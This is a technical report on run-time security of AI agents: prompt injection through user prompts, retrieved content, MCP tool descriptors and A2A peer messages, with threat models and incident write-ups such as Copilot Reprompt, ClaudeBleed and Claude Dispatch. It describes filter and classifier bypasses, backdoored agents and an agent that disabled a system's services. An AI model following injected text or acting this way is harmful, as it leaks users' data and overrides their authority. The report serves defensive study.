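# Security of AI agents at run time: attacks through user prompts, external content and protocol metadata

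## How an AI agent reads, decides and acts

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can take actions through tools. It can search a mailbox, open a web page, run a program or pay a bill, then read the result and choose its next step. Unlike a chatbot's text, which is for a person to read, an agent's text triggers actions in other software, usually with the accounts and permissions of its principal, the person or organisation on whose authority it acts. Run-time security covers the period when the agent is working and reading text from many sources, including some that strangers can write to. The main danger is prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow instructions its principal did not give or authorise.

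Trip planning is a common example of such systems. The US National Security Agency (NSA) guidance paper *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) and the A2A Protocol's introduction, *What is A2A?*, both use it. A hypothetical travel assistant has five outside connections: the traveller's email, a web browser, a payment tool, a hotel company's server, and a flight-booking agent that another firm runs. It reaches the hotel server over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets agents discover and call tools that servers offer. It reaches the flight agent over Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that lets agents discover other agents and delegate tasks to them. The traveller types that she has a conference in Lisbon in May, that the invitation is somewhere in her inbox, and that flight and hotel together must cost less than 900 euros.

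### One turn of the loop

The model can act on a mailbox or a bank card only through the harness, ordinary software that assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls and applies permissions. In a post about its coding agent Codex, OpenAI describes the harness as the part that provides the agent loop and the logic for executing actions. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the loop as taking input from a user and having a language model generate either tool calls or a reply.

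For the Lisbon request, the harness first assembles the context window, which is all the text the model reads at one step, whatever its source. The system prompt comes first and contains the developer's standing instructions, which might include asking before spending money. The tool descriptors come next. Each gives a tool's name, description and parameter schema, which the model uses to determine what the tool does and how to call it. The harness may also add the agent's memory, which consists of notes kept from earlier sessions, such as the traveller's preference for aisle seats. Her new message comes last.

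The model reads all this and produces more text. If that text is an answer to the traveller, the loop stops and waits for her. Otherwise it is a tool call, a short structured passage that names a tool and fills in its parameters. Here it names the email search and gives "Lisbon conference" as the query. The call has no effect until the harness runs it. The harness can check the call against a list of rules, ask the traveller to confirm it, refuse it, or run it straight away.

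Suppose the harness runs the search and adds the result, the full text of an email from the conference organisers, to the end of the context window. The model now has the venue and the dates, and it proposes a hotel search. The hotel server returns a list of rooms, which the harness also adds. The harness then adds a page of guest reviews from the browser and an exchange with the flight agent, and finally the model proposes a payment.

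The window therefore fills up as the agent works. OpenAI explains that each time the user writes again, the harness sends the earlier messages and tool calls along with the new message. "Context window" also refers to the limit on this growth, which is the largest number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that a model can handle in one call, including its output. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls, so harnesses have to manage the space. Unless the harness removes it, a sentence from a guest review that entered the window at the third step is still there at the ninth, when the agent uses the payment tool. A sentence saved to memory can remain after the conversation ends.

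### Tools over MCP, agents over A2A

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. By May 2026 the NSA called it the "de facto standard" for communication among AI-driven services, and in July the MCP maintainers counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main software kits that implement it. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among a host, its clients and the servers. The host corresponds to the harness. It keeps the conversation, enforces permissions and creates one client for each server. When the travel assistant connects to the hotel server, the client requests a list of tools, and the server returns definitions, each with a name, a parameter schema and, usually, a description in ordinary language. The harness places these in the context window, and the model can then call the hotel's booking tool like any other. The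 MCP specification calls such tools "model-controlled" because the model can find and invoke them based on its own reading of the situation. It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call.

The designers of MCP intended each server to receive only the information it needs and the host to keep the full conversation, so that a hotel server can't read the traveller's email. This limit doesn't apply to what servers send back. The hotel server's responses and tool descriptions can enter the same context window as the email, and the model reads them together. The July 2026 version of MCP also moves some session state into that window. Servers no longer keep a session for each connection, so a server that needs to track a half-finished booking gives the model an identifier, which the model passes back with its next call.

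A2A is a standard for communication between agents. Google launched it in April 2025 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation. The first stable version appeared in March 2026, and the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back the standard. Huawei uses it between Celia, the assistant in its operating system, and agents inside apps. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, summarises the standard as four objects: agent cards, tasks, messages and artifacts. An agent publishes an agent card, a JSON file (structured text that programs can parse) that advertises its identity, skills and address. Another agent reads the card and opens a task. The two exchange messages about the task, and the finished work comes back as an artifact. In the Lisbon example, the travel assistant is the orchestrator, the agent that chooses other agents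 and delegates work to them. It reads the flight agent's card, asks for a return flight within the remaining budget, and receives an itinerary.

A2A assumes that the remote agent is opaque, so the assistant can see the state of the task but not the model, memory or tools behind it. Ghumare adds that, in practice, an A2A agent will call MCP servers of its own. The itinerary may therefore be based on text that the traveller's own harness never handled and could not have checked.

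### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

By the time the assistant is ready to pay, its context window holds text from the developer, the traveller, the conference organisers, the hotel company and a few hotel guests, along with whatever the flight agent passed on. The traveller could easily rank these sources, since she may give the assistant orders and a hotel guest may not, but the model receives them all as one long sequence of tokens. *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) follows a request to read some financial documents and email a summary, and notes that the model processes the user's prompt and the contents of the documents identically. Rajagopalan works for a security company and the paper promotes a remedy, but the observation does not depend on the remedy, and people with no commercial interest have made it too.

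Harnesses mark where the system prompt ends and the user's message begins, and developers train models to give some parts more weight than others. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) recounts how OpenAI researchers proposed in April 2024 to train models to rank the developer's rules above the user's requests, and both above text from third parties. This helps, but Rijo calls ranking "a preference, not a partition." The markers are themselves tokens, and training makes a model more likely to follow the higher-ranked instruction without guaranteeing that it will.

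Engineers have dealt with a similar fault in databases. Suppose a web form asks for a surname, and a badly written program pastes the answer straight into a command in SQL, the language programs use to query databases. Someone who enters SQL instead of a surname can then change what the command does, and perhaps read or alter the entire database. This attack is called SQL injection, and engineers prevent it with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command containing a placeholder and supplies the surname separately as the placeholder's value. The database then does not treat the surname as part of the command, whatever characters it contains.

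In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that it is dangerous to expect prompt injection to be fixed the way SQL injection was, and that experienced web security people are prone to expect this. A database executes commands and stores values, and engineers can keep the two apart because they are different operations. A language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, and no earlier stage fixes what the command is. Software that scans for injection attempts, training that favours instructions over data, and formatting that marks untrusted text all try to impose this distinction on a technology that lacks it. They can make an attack harder, but David C thinks there is a good chance that nothing will remove the flaw the way parameterised queries removed SQL injection.

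Better engineering inside the model would not obviously remove a second difficulty. An agent is useful partly because it acts on what it reads. If the organisers' email asks attendees to stay at a particular hotel and quote a group code, the traveller wants her assistant to do that. She would not want it to comply if the same email asked for a copy of everything in her inbox. Both requests come from a third party in the body of a document, and they differ in whether she would have authorised them, which she may never have put into words.

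David C suggests replacing the SQL injection comparison with an older one, the confused deputy, which is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into using them on their behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" and recommends assuming that some attacks will get through and using ordinary software to limit what the model can do when that happens. This argument is about current models and is a claim of likelihood, not proof. At the Infosecurity Europe conference in June 2026, Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security and a contributor to OWASP, the volunteer body that ranks software risks, still described prompt injection as an unsolved architectural problem. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fogel gave the same reason: models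 take in everything as one sequence, with no dependable way to enforce different privileges within it.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

According to Rijo, the company Preamble privately reported prompt injection to OpenAI in May 2022, calling it "command injection". That September, the data scientist Riley Goodside showed publicly that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, would follow an instruction inside text it had been told to translate. Goodside also tried adding increasingly elaborate warnings to the model against such instructions. A day after the first examples, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the problem after SQL injection. Within the week, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* about knowing how to prevent SQL injection but having no idea how to prevent prompt injection reliably.

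In those early cases the attacker was typically the person at the keyboard. Direct prompt injection arrives in the user's own input. Often the user is the attacker and the developer is the victim, as when someone gets a company's customer-service agent to reveal its system prompt or ignore a rule. The user can also be the victim. If the traveller pastes text from a website into her request without reading it closely, any instructions a stranger put in that text reach the model as part of her request. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) describe a trick of this kind in *Not what you've signed up for*. They discuss it alongside indirect attacks because a stranger wrote the text, but the injection is direct because the text arrives in the user's own input.

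In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads while working, and so needs no direct access to the agent. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues pointed out that research had so far assumed an attacker who prompts the model in person. This assumption failed once applications began to fetch web pages and documents for the model to read. An attacker could leave instructions where a search was likely to find them, or email them to someone whose assistant reads the inbox. Greshake and colleagues tested such attacks on real products and on applications they had built on GPT-4. Microsoft's search assistant, Bing Chat, had a sidebar that could read whatever page the user had open, and text on the page that was invisible to the user was enough to steer it. These qualitative examples showed that the attacks were possible but did not measure how often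 they would work. The researchers also made a comparison that still holds: when a model is connected to other software, having it process untrusted text is like running a stranger's code.

In early 2023, Bing Chat mostly searched and answered questions, so a successful injection usually led to a misleading or hostile answer. The travel assistant can also read private email and spend money. A direct attack requires getting text into the traveller's own message, but an indirect attack only requires writing something the assistant will read while planning a trip, such as a promotional email, a hotel review, a hotel server's description of its booking tool, or the list of skills on a flight agent's card.

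## The threat model: channels, attackers and assets

A hotel guest who posts a review and a company that runs a flight-booking agent can both get text into the travel assistant's input, but at different moments and with different powers. Security researchers describe such differences in a threat model, which states what the attacker can do, which parts of the system the defender trusts, and what counts as a loss. A defence that works under one threat model may be useless under another, and published threat models for agents differ more than readers might expect from the terms they share.

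### The action as a function of the channels

Let $C_t$ stand for everything in the context window at step $t$, sorted by the route it took to get there:

$$C_t = (S,\ U_t,\ D_t,\ R_t,\ M_t,\ P_t)$$

$S$ is the system prompt, $U_t$ the user's messages, $D_t$ the tool descriptors, $R_t$ the content that tools have retrieved, $M_t$ the agent's memory, and $P_t$ the messages and cards from peer agents. The window also contains the model's own earlier text and tool calls. The formula leaves them out because no outsider writes them, although any of the six channels may have influenced them. A model with weights $\theta$ then produces an action, which is either an answer or a tool call:

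$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid C_t)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ gives each possible action a probability that depends on the window, and $\sim$ means that the model draws its action from those probabilities. Mostafavi (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, describes an agent's behaviour in much the same way and points out that a small change in wording can produce a very different series of tool calls. The same attack may therefore work on one run and fail on the next, so researchers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's stated goal.

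Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClawGuard*, write down the step that closes the loop. The tool returns a string $o_t$, and the harness appends it to the history $H_t$:

$$H_{t+1} = H_t \cdot (\text{tool},\ o_t)$$

Nothing in this step checks what $o_t$ contains.

The attacker controls the text in one or more channels, and therefore some of the inputs to $\pi_\theta$, but cannot change the model's weights, the harness's code or the operating system. The table shows the usual arrangement for each channel, though products differ.

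| Channel | Who can write to it | When the agent reads it | Whether the user sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The developer, or the organisation that operates the agent | At every step | Usually not |
| User message | The user, and the author of anything the user pastes in | When the user sends it, and at later steps | Yes, though perhaps without reading it closely |
| Tool descriptors | Whoever supplies the tool, such as the operator of an MCP server | Once the harness has loaded them, before the first call to the tool | Seldom in full |
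| Retrieved content | Anyone who can publish a page, send an email, post a review, share a file or answer an API request | After the tool call that fetches it | Only if the user opens the source, and hidden text not even then |
| Memory | The agent, drawing on any other channel, and sometimes the user | In later steps or sessions, when the harness loads the note | Only if the user inspects the stored notes |
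| Peer messages and agent cards | The remote agent's operator, and anyone whose text reached that agent | Cards before delegation, messages during the task | Often only the orchestrator's summary |

An outsider rarely writes to memory directly. More often, the agent retrieves content containing the outsider's text and copies it into its notes, so brief access gives the outsider lasting influence. Outsiders also reach messages between agents indirectly. Deng, Gui and Zhang (2026), in *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web*, treat every interface where an agent receives or emits information as a trust boundary, a point where material from a less trusted source enters a more trusted part of the system. They note that when agents delegate to one another, a task description that an attacker altered at one hop can travel down the whole chain.

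Many harnesses also load skills, which are reusable bundles of instructions, templates and scripts for a particular kind of job. A skill's short description works like a tool descriptor. The skill's body consists of instructions by design, and Zhao and colleagues argue that this makes it impossible to tell a malicious addition from ordinary guidance without considering what the user is trying to do.

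### What counts as a violation

Let $A(g, H_t)$ be the set of actions, including disclosures, that a principal with goal $g$ would authorise after history $H_t$. The agent commits a violation when it takes an action $a_t$ outside that set.

The definition has to include the history because an action can be harmless at one point and harmful later. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) gives the example of network access, which suits a weather query but may be unsafe once the agent has read sensitive local data. In an example from *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a maintenance document tells an agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a local file into a DNS record, an entry in the internet's public address system. The value is really a server credential, so two routine steps, reading a file and updating a DNS record, together reveal it to the outsider who controls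 the domain. *AGATE* therefore treats who authorised an action and where its data came from as separate questions, since permission to read a value does not include permission to send it.

The weak point of the definition is the set $A$, which nobody can write out in full. Researchers have to substitute something they can write down:

- Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *AgentS4D*, a test suite for agents that do office work, fix the user's objective and a list of forbidden signals for each case before the run. They do not treat an agent's ability to see a file as permission to use it.
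- Zhang and colleagues accept only the operator's declarations and approvals that the harness itself issued, so a sentence in a document claiming that someone approved a payment counts for nothing.
- Zhao and colleagues derive rules from the user's request and ask the user to confirm them.

All of these substitutes are imperfect. A list of forbidden signals misses harms that nobody anticipated, and an operator's declarations may forbid something the traveller would have welcomed.

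Researchers must also decide whether a blocked attempt counts as unsafe. For harms such as privilege escalation (gaining permissions beyond those granted), Zhou and colleagues count the attempt even if the environment stops it. For data leaks, they commonly require evidence in an output, a receipt from an outside service, or stored state. The 68 per cent of runs they rate unsafe therefore include both attempts and completed harms. They judge task completion separately, because an agent can produce a good report and also leak a file.

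### Where published models place the attacker

In AgentS4D, the attacker controls exactly one of six entry sources: the current user message, an uploaded file, a web page, a skill, long-term memory, or an MCP or similar tool service. Zhou and colleagues label the source by the immediate carrier of the hostile text. If an uncompromised file reader opens a poisoned document, the source is the document. When the carrier is the user message, they add hostile text to it without changing the user's real objective, as if the user had pasted in someone else's text.

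This attacker knows the task, the file layout and which harness is running, but must prepare the text in advance and cannot watch the run or revise the attack. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts to it, could do more. Zhou and colleagues also exclude colluding agents and attacks that use several sources at once. Their six sources do not include messages from peer agents, so their results do not directly measure the risk in A2A delegation.

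AGATE is a defence that runs inside the harness. Zhang and colleagues divide its setting into three layers: the model context, which corresponds to $C_t$; the harness; and the host assets, which are the files, credentials, processes and outside destinations that tool calls affect. An attacker usually enters through the context, and they assess security by changes to the assets. The attackers they consider are stronger than those in AgentS4D because they may know the policy, adapt their text, and spread an attack over several tools or sessions.

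Zhang and colleagues also treat the user as a possible attacker. This makes sense only when someone else operates the agent, as when a company gives its staff an assistant and restricts what they may ask of it. The traveller who runs her own assistant is both operator and user, so nothing she asks of it can exceed her authority.

ClawGuard, another run-time defence, has a narrower threat model. Its attacker can write anything into a tool's output but cannot see the system prompt or the conversation before the injection. Zhao and colleagues leave direct prompt injection out of scope and list three routes: web and local content, poisoned MCP tools, and skill files. Their formal definition does not fully cover poisoned MCP tools, because it places the hostile text in a tool's return value, while a poisoned descriptor influences the model at registration, before any tool has returned anything.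 Treating descriptors as a separate channel, as $C_t$ does, covers this case.

The attacker in ToolGuardian controls the tool's code. The hotel's booking tool could have an accurate-looking description, book the room correctly, and also copy the traveller's passport details to another server. It might do so only for certain inputs, so that a trial run would not reveal the copying. This attacker changes what happens after the model has chosen a reasonable action, not the inputs to $\pi_\theta$, so training a model to resist injected instructions would not help. Ravindran and Deochake include prompt injection in their scope only when it results in unsafe tool behaviour.

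An attacker who controls the text an agent reads can get the agent to run the attacker's code. In *SoK*, a survey of what agents depend on at run time, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also use the example of a travel agent, which reads a blog post about a hotel discount, then downloads and runs a software library that the post recommends. They call this attacker a "man-in-the-environment", who leaves material in public places and waits for an agent to fetch it. The name adapts "man-in-the-middle", the established term for someone who intercepts traffic between two parties.

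### What the defender has to trust

Every threat model assumes that some parts of the system work correctly. Engineers call these parts the trusted computing base, and they try to keep it small because a fault in it can compromise everything that depends on it. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies OpenClaw, an agent that takes instructions through messaging apps and can perform high-privilege operations on its host. The paper's trusted computing base consists of the agent's core, the hardware, the operating system, standard cryptography, and the infrastructure that runs the model, including the model's weights.

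Trusting the weights means assuming only that nobody has tampered with them. Zhang and colleagues state that the model may still follow misleading instructions, and they disregard its statements that an action is safe or approved.

Zhang and colleagues' trusted base contains the code that makes each decision, the adapters that connect it to a harness, the operator's declarations, and the records of approvals and data sources. It also includes the host's mechanisms for intercepting tool calls, delivering genuine approvals and protecting stored policy. Zhang and colleagues concede that they still depend on these mechanisms even though they exclude the rest of the harness from the trusted base. For instance, if a tool starts a separate process that acts later, a check on the original call may never detect the effect.

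A user can also weaken the trusted parts without an attack. OpenClaw's settings let users turn off plugin signature verification and the sandbox that limits what running code can access. Zhang and colleagues therefore list the defence's own configuration among the assets to protect, alongside credentials and memory.

### Four kinds of harm

Security engineers traditionally divide harm into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and Deng and colleagues adapt all three to OpenClaw. Mostafavi adds accountability as a separate dimension of trustworthiness. Accountability matters more for agents than for ordinary programs because an agent acts in someone else's name.

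An agent breaches confidentiality when it gives private data to someone the principal has not authorised to receive it. The data may be an email, a password, a session token (which keeps a user logged in) or a note in the agent's memory. For example, text on a hotel page might lead the travel assistant to include the traveller's private emails in a booking request, when the hotel was authorised to receive only her name and dates.

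Integrity covers the agent's decisions and memory as well as the files and accounts it can change. A planted review might cause the assistant to choose a worse hotel within the 900-euro budget. The traveller would still get a room and a valid confirmation, so she may never learn that an attacker influenced the choice.

Availability is the principal's ability to get the work done in reasonable time and at a reasonable cost. If the flight agent answers every message with another request for details, the assistant may use up its allowance of model calls before it books anything. Deng and colleagues include endless reasoning loops of this kind but exclude network-level denial of service, in which an attacker floods a server with traffic.

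Accountability means that someone can establish afterwards who authorised an action and which input led to it. If the traveller finds a charge for a non-refundable room and the log doesn't record what her assistant had read, she cannot tell whether her own request, the hotel server or the flight agent's itinerary prompted the payment. Zhang and colleagues add that a useful record must distinguish an approval the harness issued from a claim of approval in a document, and a tool's reported result from what actually happened.

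One attack can cause several of these harms, and researchers count them differently. Zhou and colleagues give each test case one primary harm out of nine, such as data leakage, destructive action or goal hijacking, to avoid counting one chain of events several times. They add another only for a separate consequence that they check with its own evidence. Zhang and colleagues also use nine categories but let them overlap, so a chain that exposes a password and then transmits it receives two labels. The two projects' totals are therefore not comparable.

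### The names that OWASP and MITRE use

Practitioners mostly discuss these threats using terms from two public catalogues. OWASP released one of them in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) presents the list as a response to real incidents and names an incident for most entries. The entries below shorten that source's descriptions and, for the first four, also draw on TechRepublic's summary, *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. The last column relates each entry to the threat model above.

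| OWASP entry | What goes wrong | Place in the threat model |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Malicious content changes the agent's objective or decisions | Any text channel |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully | The action |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent reuses, escalates or leaks credentials it inherited | The action and the assets |
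| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Compromised tools, prompts, plugins or agents alter behaviour or expose data | Descriptors, tool code and peers |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Natural-language input leads to the running of code | The action |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Planted text changes behaviour long after the first interaction | Memory and the rest of the window |
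| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Forged messages misdirect other agents | Peer messages |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | False signals spread and grow through automated pipelines | Harm across several agents |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Polished explanations persuade people to approve harmful actions | The person who approves |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent conceals things or acts on its own initiative | Outside, unless an attacker caused it |

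The list works as a checklist, but it mixes routes of entry with mechanisms and consequences, so one incident can belong under several headings. For example, a poisoned email that makes the assistant send out private files would be both goal hijack and tool misuse.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, organises its *ATLAS* catalogue (2026) by what an attacker does. Version 2026.07 has sixteen tactics, which are attackers' purposes, such as initial access, persistence, exfiltration (sending private data to someone not entitled to it) and impact. Each tactic has techniques, which MITRE grades as feasible, demonstrated or realised. The security company Zenity worked with MITRE on the first 14 techniques and sub-techniques specific to agents.

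MITRE ATLAS divides prompt injection into three sub-techniques. In *Direct* injection, the adversary is a user of the model. In *Indirect* injection, the text comes through a separate data channel, such as a website or database. In *Triggered* injection, a user action or an event in the victim's environment activates the text. MITRE defines direct injection by who the attacker is, while this report defines it by the channel, so the two definitions classify the case of a traveller who innocently pastes in a stranger's text differently.

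Other techniques in MITRE's ATLAS correspond closely to the channels. *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* covers altered descriptions and parameters as well as hidden logic in the code, so it includes both the poisoned descriptors discussed in ClawGuard and the malicious implementations discussed in ToolGuardian. *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers instructions that an attacker inserts into memory or a long conversation. *LLM Prompt Self-Replication* covers text that spreads from one model to another.

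An analyst can describe an attack as a sequence of techniques. For example, an attack that uses a poisoned review to leak an email would begin with indirect prompt injection and end with MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, which sends the private data out in the parameters of a seemingly legitimate tool call. MITRE (2026) analysed OpenClaw this way to find chokepoints, which are techniques that attackers rely on and that defenders might therefore block first.

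Threats to confidentiality, integrity and availability are easy to place in both the OWASP and MITRE catalogues. For example, MITRE's *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation* describes deletions that damage data and interrupt services. Neither OWASP's ten entries nor MITRE's sixteen tactics include a separate heading for accountability.

### What the threat model leaves out

ATLAS also covers attacks on training and on the model itself. These fall outside run-time security because poisoning the training data or editing the weights changes $\pi_\theta$, the function that the threat model holds fixed. Backdoors blur this boundary because the weakness exists before the agent starts work but is triggered at run time. Deng, Gui and Zhang describe backdoored agents that behave normally under standard tests and fail badly when a trigger appears. The trigger might arrive on a web page, as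 an injected instruction would, but it need not look like an instruction.

Model theft is also outside the threat model, because it targets the developer's weights, which the agent doesn't handle for its principal. The system prompt is in scope because it is in the context window and a user may persuade the agent to reveal it. MITRE's *Extract LLM System Prompt* entry treats it as valuable intellectual property.

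The last exclusion is an agent's own misconduct, where no attacker is involved. Deng and colleagues present a case from OpenClaw in which a user asked for a basic security check. The agent changed the firewall and stopped services, in steps that each looked reasonable, until the system became inaccessible. An attack could have caused the same loss of integrity and availability, and a log of the agent's commands alone might not be enough to tell the two apart.

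## Attacks that arrive in the user's own prompt

In the threat model, the user's messages have their own channel, $U_t$, and developers often treat everything in it as what the user wants. This can go wrong in two ways. A malicious user may try to get the agent to do something its operator forbids. An honest user may send a prompt that someone else partly or wholly wrote, because a link filled it in, the user pasted it from a website, or another program submitted it. Both are direct prompt injection, but a defence against one may not stop the other.

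### When the user is the attacker

Suppose a hotel chain runs a customer-service agent whose account can read every booking, but a guest is entitled to see only her own. If she persuades the agent to show her a stranger's booking, she gains access that the chain never gave her. The system prompt is another target, since it may contain confidential business rules or, if the developer was careless, a password.

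In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) ran small tests of this kind. They gave one agent a secret code and told it not to reveal the code. Plain requests for the code failed every time. Questions about the agent's earlier input exposed it, so the researchers added a filter that dropped any reply containing the code. The filter matched only the exact string, and they got past it in all five attempts by having the model write the code in a different format.

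Another agent could write and run programs but was instructed not to open a file of settings and credentials. A separate classifier screened each request for signs of injection. It caught an openly hostile request but passed one that falsely described the file as harmless, and the agent then read the file in four of five trials. A group of agents, one of which could read files for the others, disclosed the file in all five trials when given the same false assurance and in two of five without it.

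Five trials on small or old models, such as an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, provide little evidence of how often such attacks succeed on current products. The classifier's mistake is more informative, because it judged the wording of the request when the breach depended on whether the user was allowed to read the file. A polite request for a forbidden file may not look suspicious.

Test suites usually treat malicious users and tampered prompts separately. Zhou and colleagues note that two earlier suites, AgentHarm and SafeArena, test agents with openly harmful requests from users, whereas AgentS4D tampers with an honest user's message. An agent that reliably refuses harmful requests may therefore still do badly when an honest user's prompt has been tampered with.

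### Links that fill in the prompt

Many assistants accept a prompt inside a web address, so a website can offer a button that opens the visitor's assistant with a question already entered. An attacker can use the same feature to enter a prompt of their own in the visitor's assistant.

Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes such an attack on Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. The link led to Microsoft's genuine site, where Copilot ran the prompt as if the user had typed it. Copilot's safeguards against sending private data to outside sites covered only the first web request. The prompt also directed Copilot to the researchers' server for further instructions, so an attack that began in the user's prompt continued through retrieved content. According to Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026), the researchers extracted the user's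 name, location and details from the chat history, and the attack continued after the user closed the chat. BeyondMachines, a security news service, reports that Varonis told Microsoft about the flaw in August 2025 and that Microsoft patched it on 13 January 2026.

Varonis found two more attacks of this type within the year. SearchLeak affected Microsoft's business version of Copilot and could expose a user's inbox and company files. *CoSnitch* (2026) describes the other, which again affected Copilot Personal. Prefilled links there normally put text in the input box and waited for the user to press Enter, but an undocumented option made the prompt run as soon as the page loaded. The prompt could then do anything the user's own instructions could, including access connected email, files and calendars. Microsoft patched CoSnitch in August 2026, and Varonis saw no evidence that criminals had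 used it.

Businesses have already used prefilled links for advertising. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts meant to influence what an assistant would later recommend. They came from 31 real businesses, including a security vendor. Most were behind buttons that offered an AI summary of a page. These prompts asked for the summary but also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft calls this "AI recommendation poisoning" and traced its spread to free tools that marketers can add to a website.

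Microsoft counted attempts, not successes, and says the effect varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in Copilot. These prompts are harder to classify than the Varonis attacks because the user wants part of what the prompt asks for. Someone who clicks for a summary has authorised the summary but doesn't know about the request to remember the company, and both arrive in a single message from the user's account.

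Microsoft lists pasting as another route, and it needs no software flaw. If the traveller copies a "perfect trip planner" prompt from a forum and submits it, the harness receives exactly that text.

### Prompts that other software submits

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension from Anthropic that lets its model Claude read pages and act in the user's signed-in accounts. In April 2026, the security company LayerX found that the extension accepted any command from Anthropic's site, claude.ai, without checking which script had sent it. This flaw, which LayerX named ClaudeBleed, let another extension insert a script into the site and send Claude any instruction. Anthropic responded in May by limiting outside callers to nine fixed tasks.

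Manifold Security, another security company, then found that other extensions could still trigger those tasks. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, explains that Claude for Chrome started a task whenever a certain element on the claude.ai page was clicked. Browsers mark whether a click came from a person or a script, but the extension did not check this mark. Three of the nine tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc and calendar. Three others operate DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow, and the last three are practice prompts for new users.

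The attack works only if the victim has Claude for Chrome with browser control turned on, which is the default after setup, and a second extension that can run scripts on claude.ai. That extension may be malicious from the start or become malicious through a compromised update. In the default mode, the user must also click an approval box before Claude reads anything. If the user has chosen "Act without asking", the task runs without approval. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in the automatic mode on CVSS, the standard severity scale. Manifold demonstrated the trigger. The attacker can choose among nine prompts that Anthropic wrote but can't alter their wording, which is a real improvement on ClaudeBleed.

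Manifold reported the forged click on 21 May, along with a second weakness that let a setting in the address of the extension's side panel turn off all permission checks. Only the extension could set that address, so an attacker would need another flaw to exploit it. Anthropic acknowledged both reports the next day and then closed them. It said it was already tracking the forged-click problem under the ClaudeBleed report, which remained open "pending a complete fix". It considered the second report informative only, because the extension used the setting only for tasks the user had already asked it to run unattended. The Hacker News unpacked the version released on 7 July, found both weaknesses still there, and reported no patch as of 14 July. By then, Anthropic had marked its internal ClaudeBleed report as resolved. Outsiders could not tell whether a fix was coming or the company had accepted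 the remaining risk.

In November 2026, Gal Weizman of Forever Security described a more serious case in *ThisBash Escape*. Claude Desktop can run commands on the user's computer, and a feature called Dispatch let people send it tasks from their phones. Dispatch also accepted tasks from an ordinary signed-in session on claude.ai, so an extension with control of that site could submit them. In the test, Claude did not install an unfamiliar software package at first, but went ahead after the researchers sent a reassuring follow-up in the user's name. The package only opened the calculator, a standard harmless way to prove that an attacker could run code.

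Claude asked for approval before acting, but the approval buttons appeared on the web page that the extension controlled, and the extension clicked them. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026), the attack required Dispatch to be on and the computer to be awake, and the researchers knew of no real attacks. Anthropic accepted the report as valid but closed it as a duplicate of a problem it had found itself. It told the researchers that it would retire Dispatch, targeting the end of October, but existing users could still use it in early November.

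### Why signing in does not show who wrote the prompt

Authentication establishes which account a message came from, and it did so correctly in the Copilot and Claude attacks. The victims were signed in, and nobody stole a password. A stronger login, such as a code sent to the user's phone, would not have stopped the attacks, because the attacker's text entered a session that the user had already opened. Weizman concludes that a signed-in web session is not, by itself, evidence that the user authorised a command.

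The same gap defeats the practice of training models to rank the user's requests above text from third parties. For a piece of text $x$ in the context window, let $c(x)$ be the channel it arrived through and $w(x)$ the person who wrote it. A model trained on the ranking gives $x$ a weight that depends on $c(x)$. This protects the user only if

$$c(x) = U_t \ \Rightarrow\ w(x) = \text{user}$$

A prefilled link can put a stranger's text in the user's prompt. The harness labels that text as the user's message, so the model ranks it above everything the agent retrieves. The better a model follows this ranking, the more faithfully it would obey the attacker. If the agent later read a page warning about the link the user had clicked, the ranking would require it to give the warning less weight than the attack. The label also matters in practice. Zhou and colleagues found that agents behaved very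 differently when the same kind of manipulation reached them through different channels.

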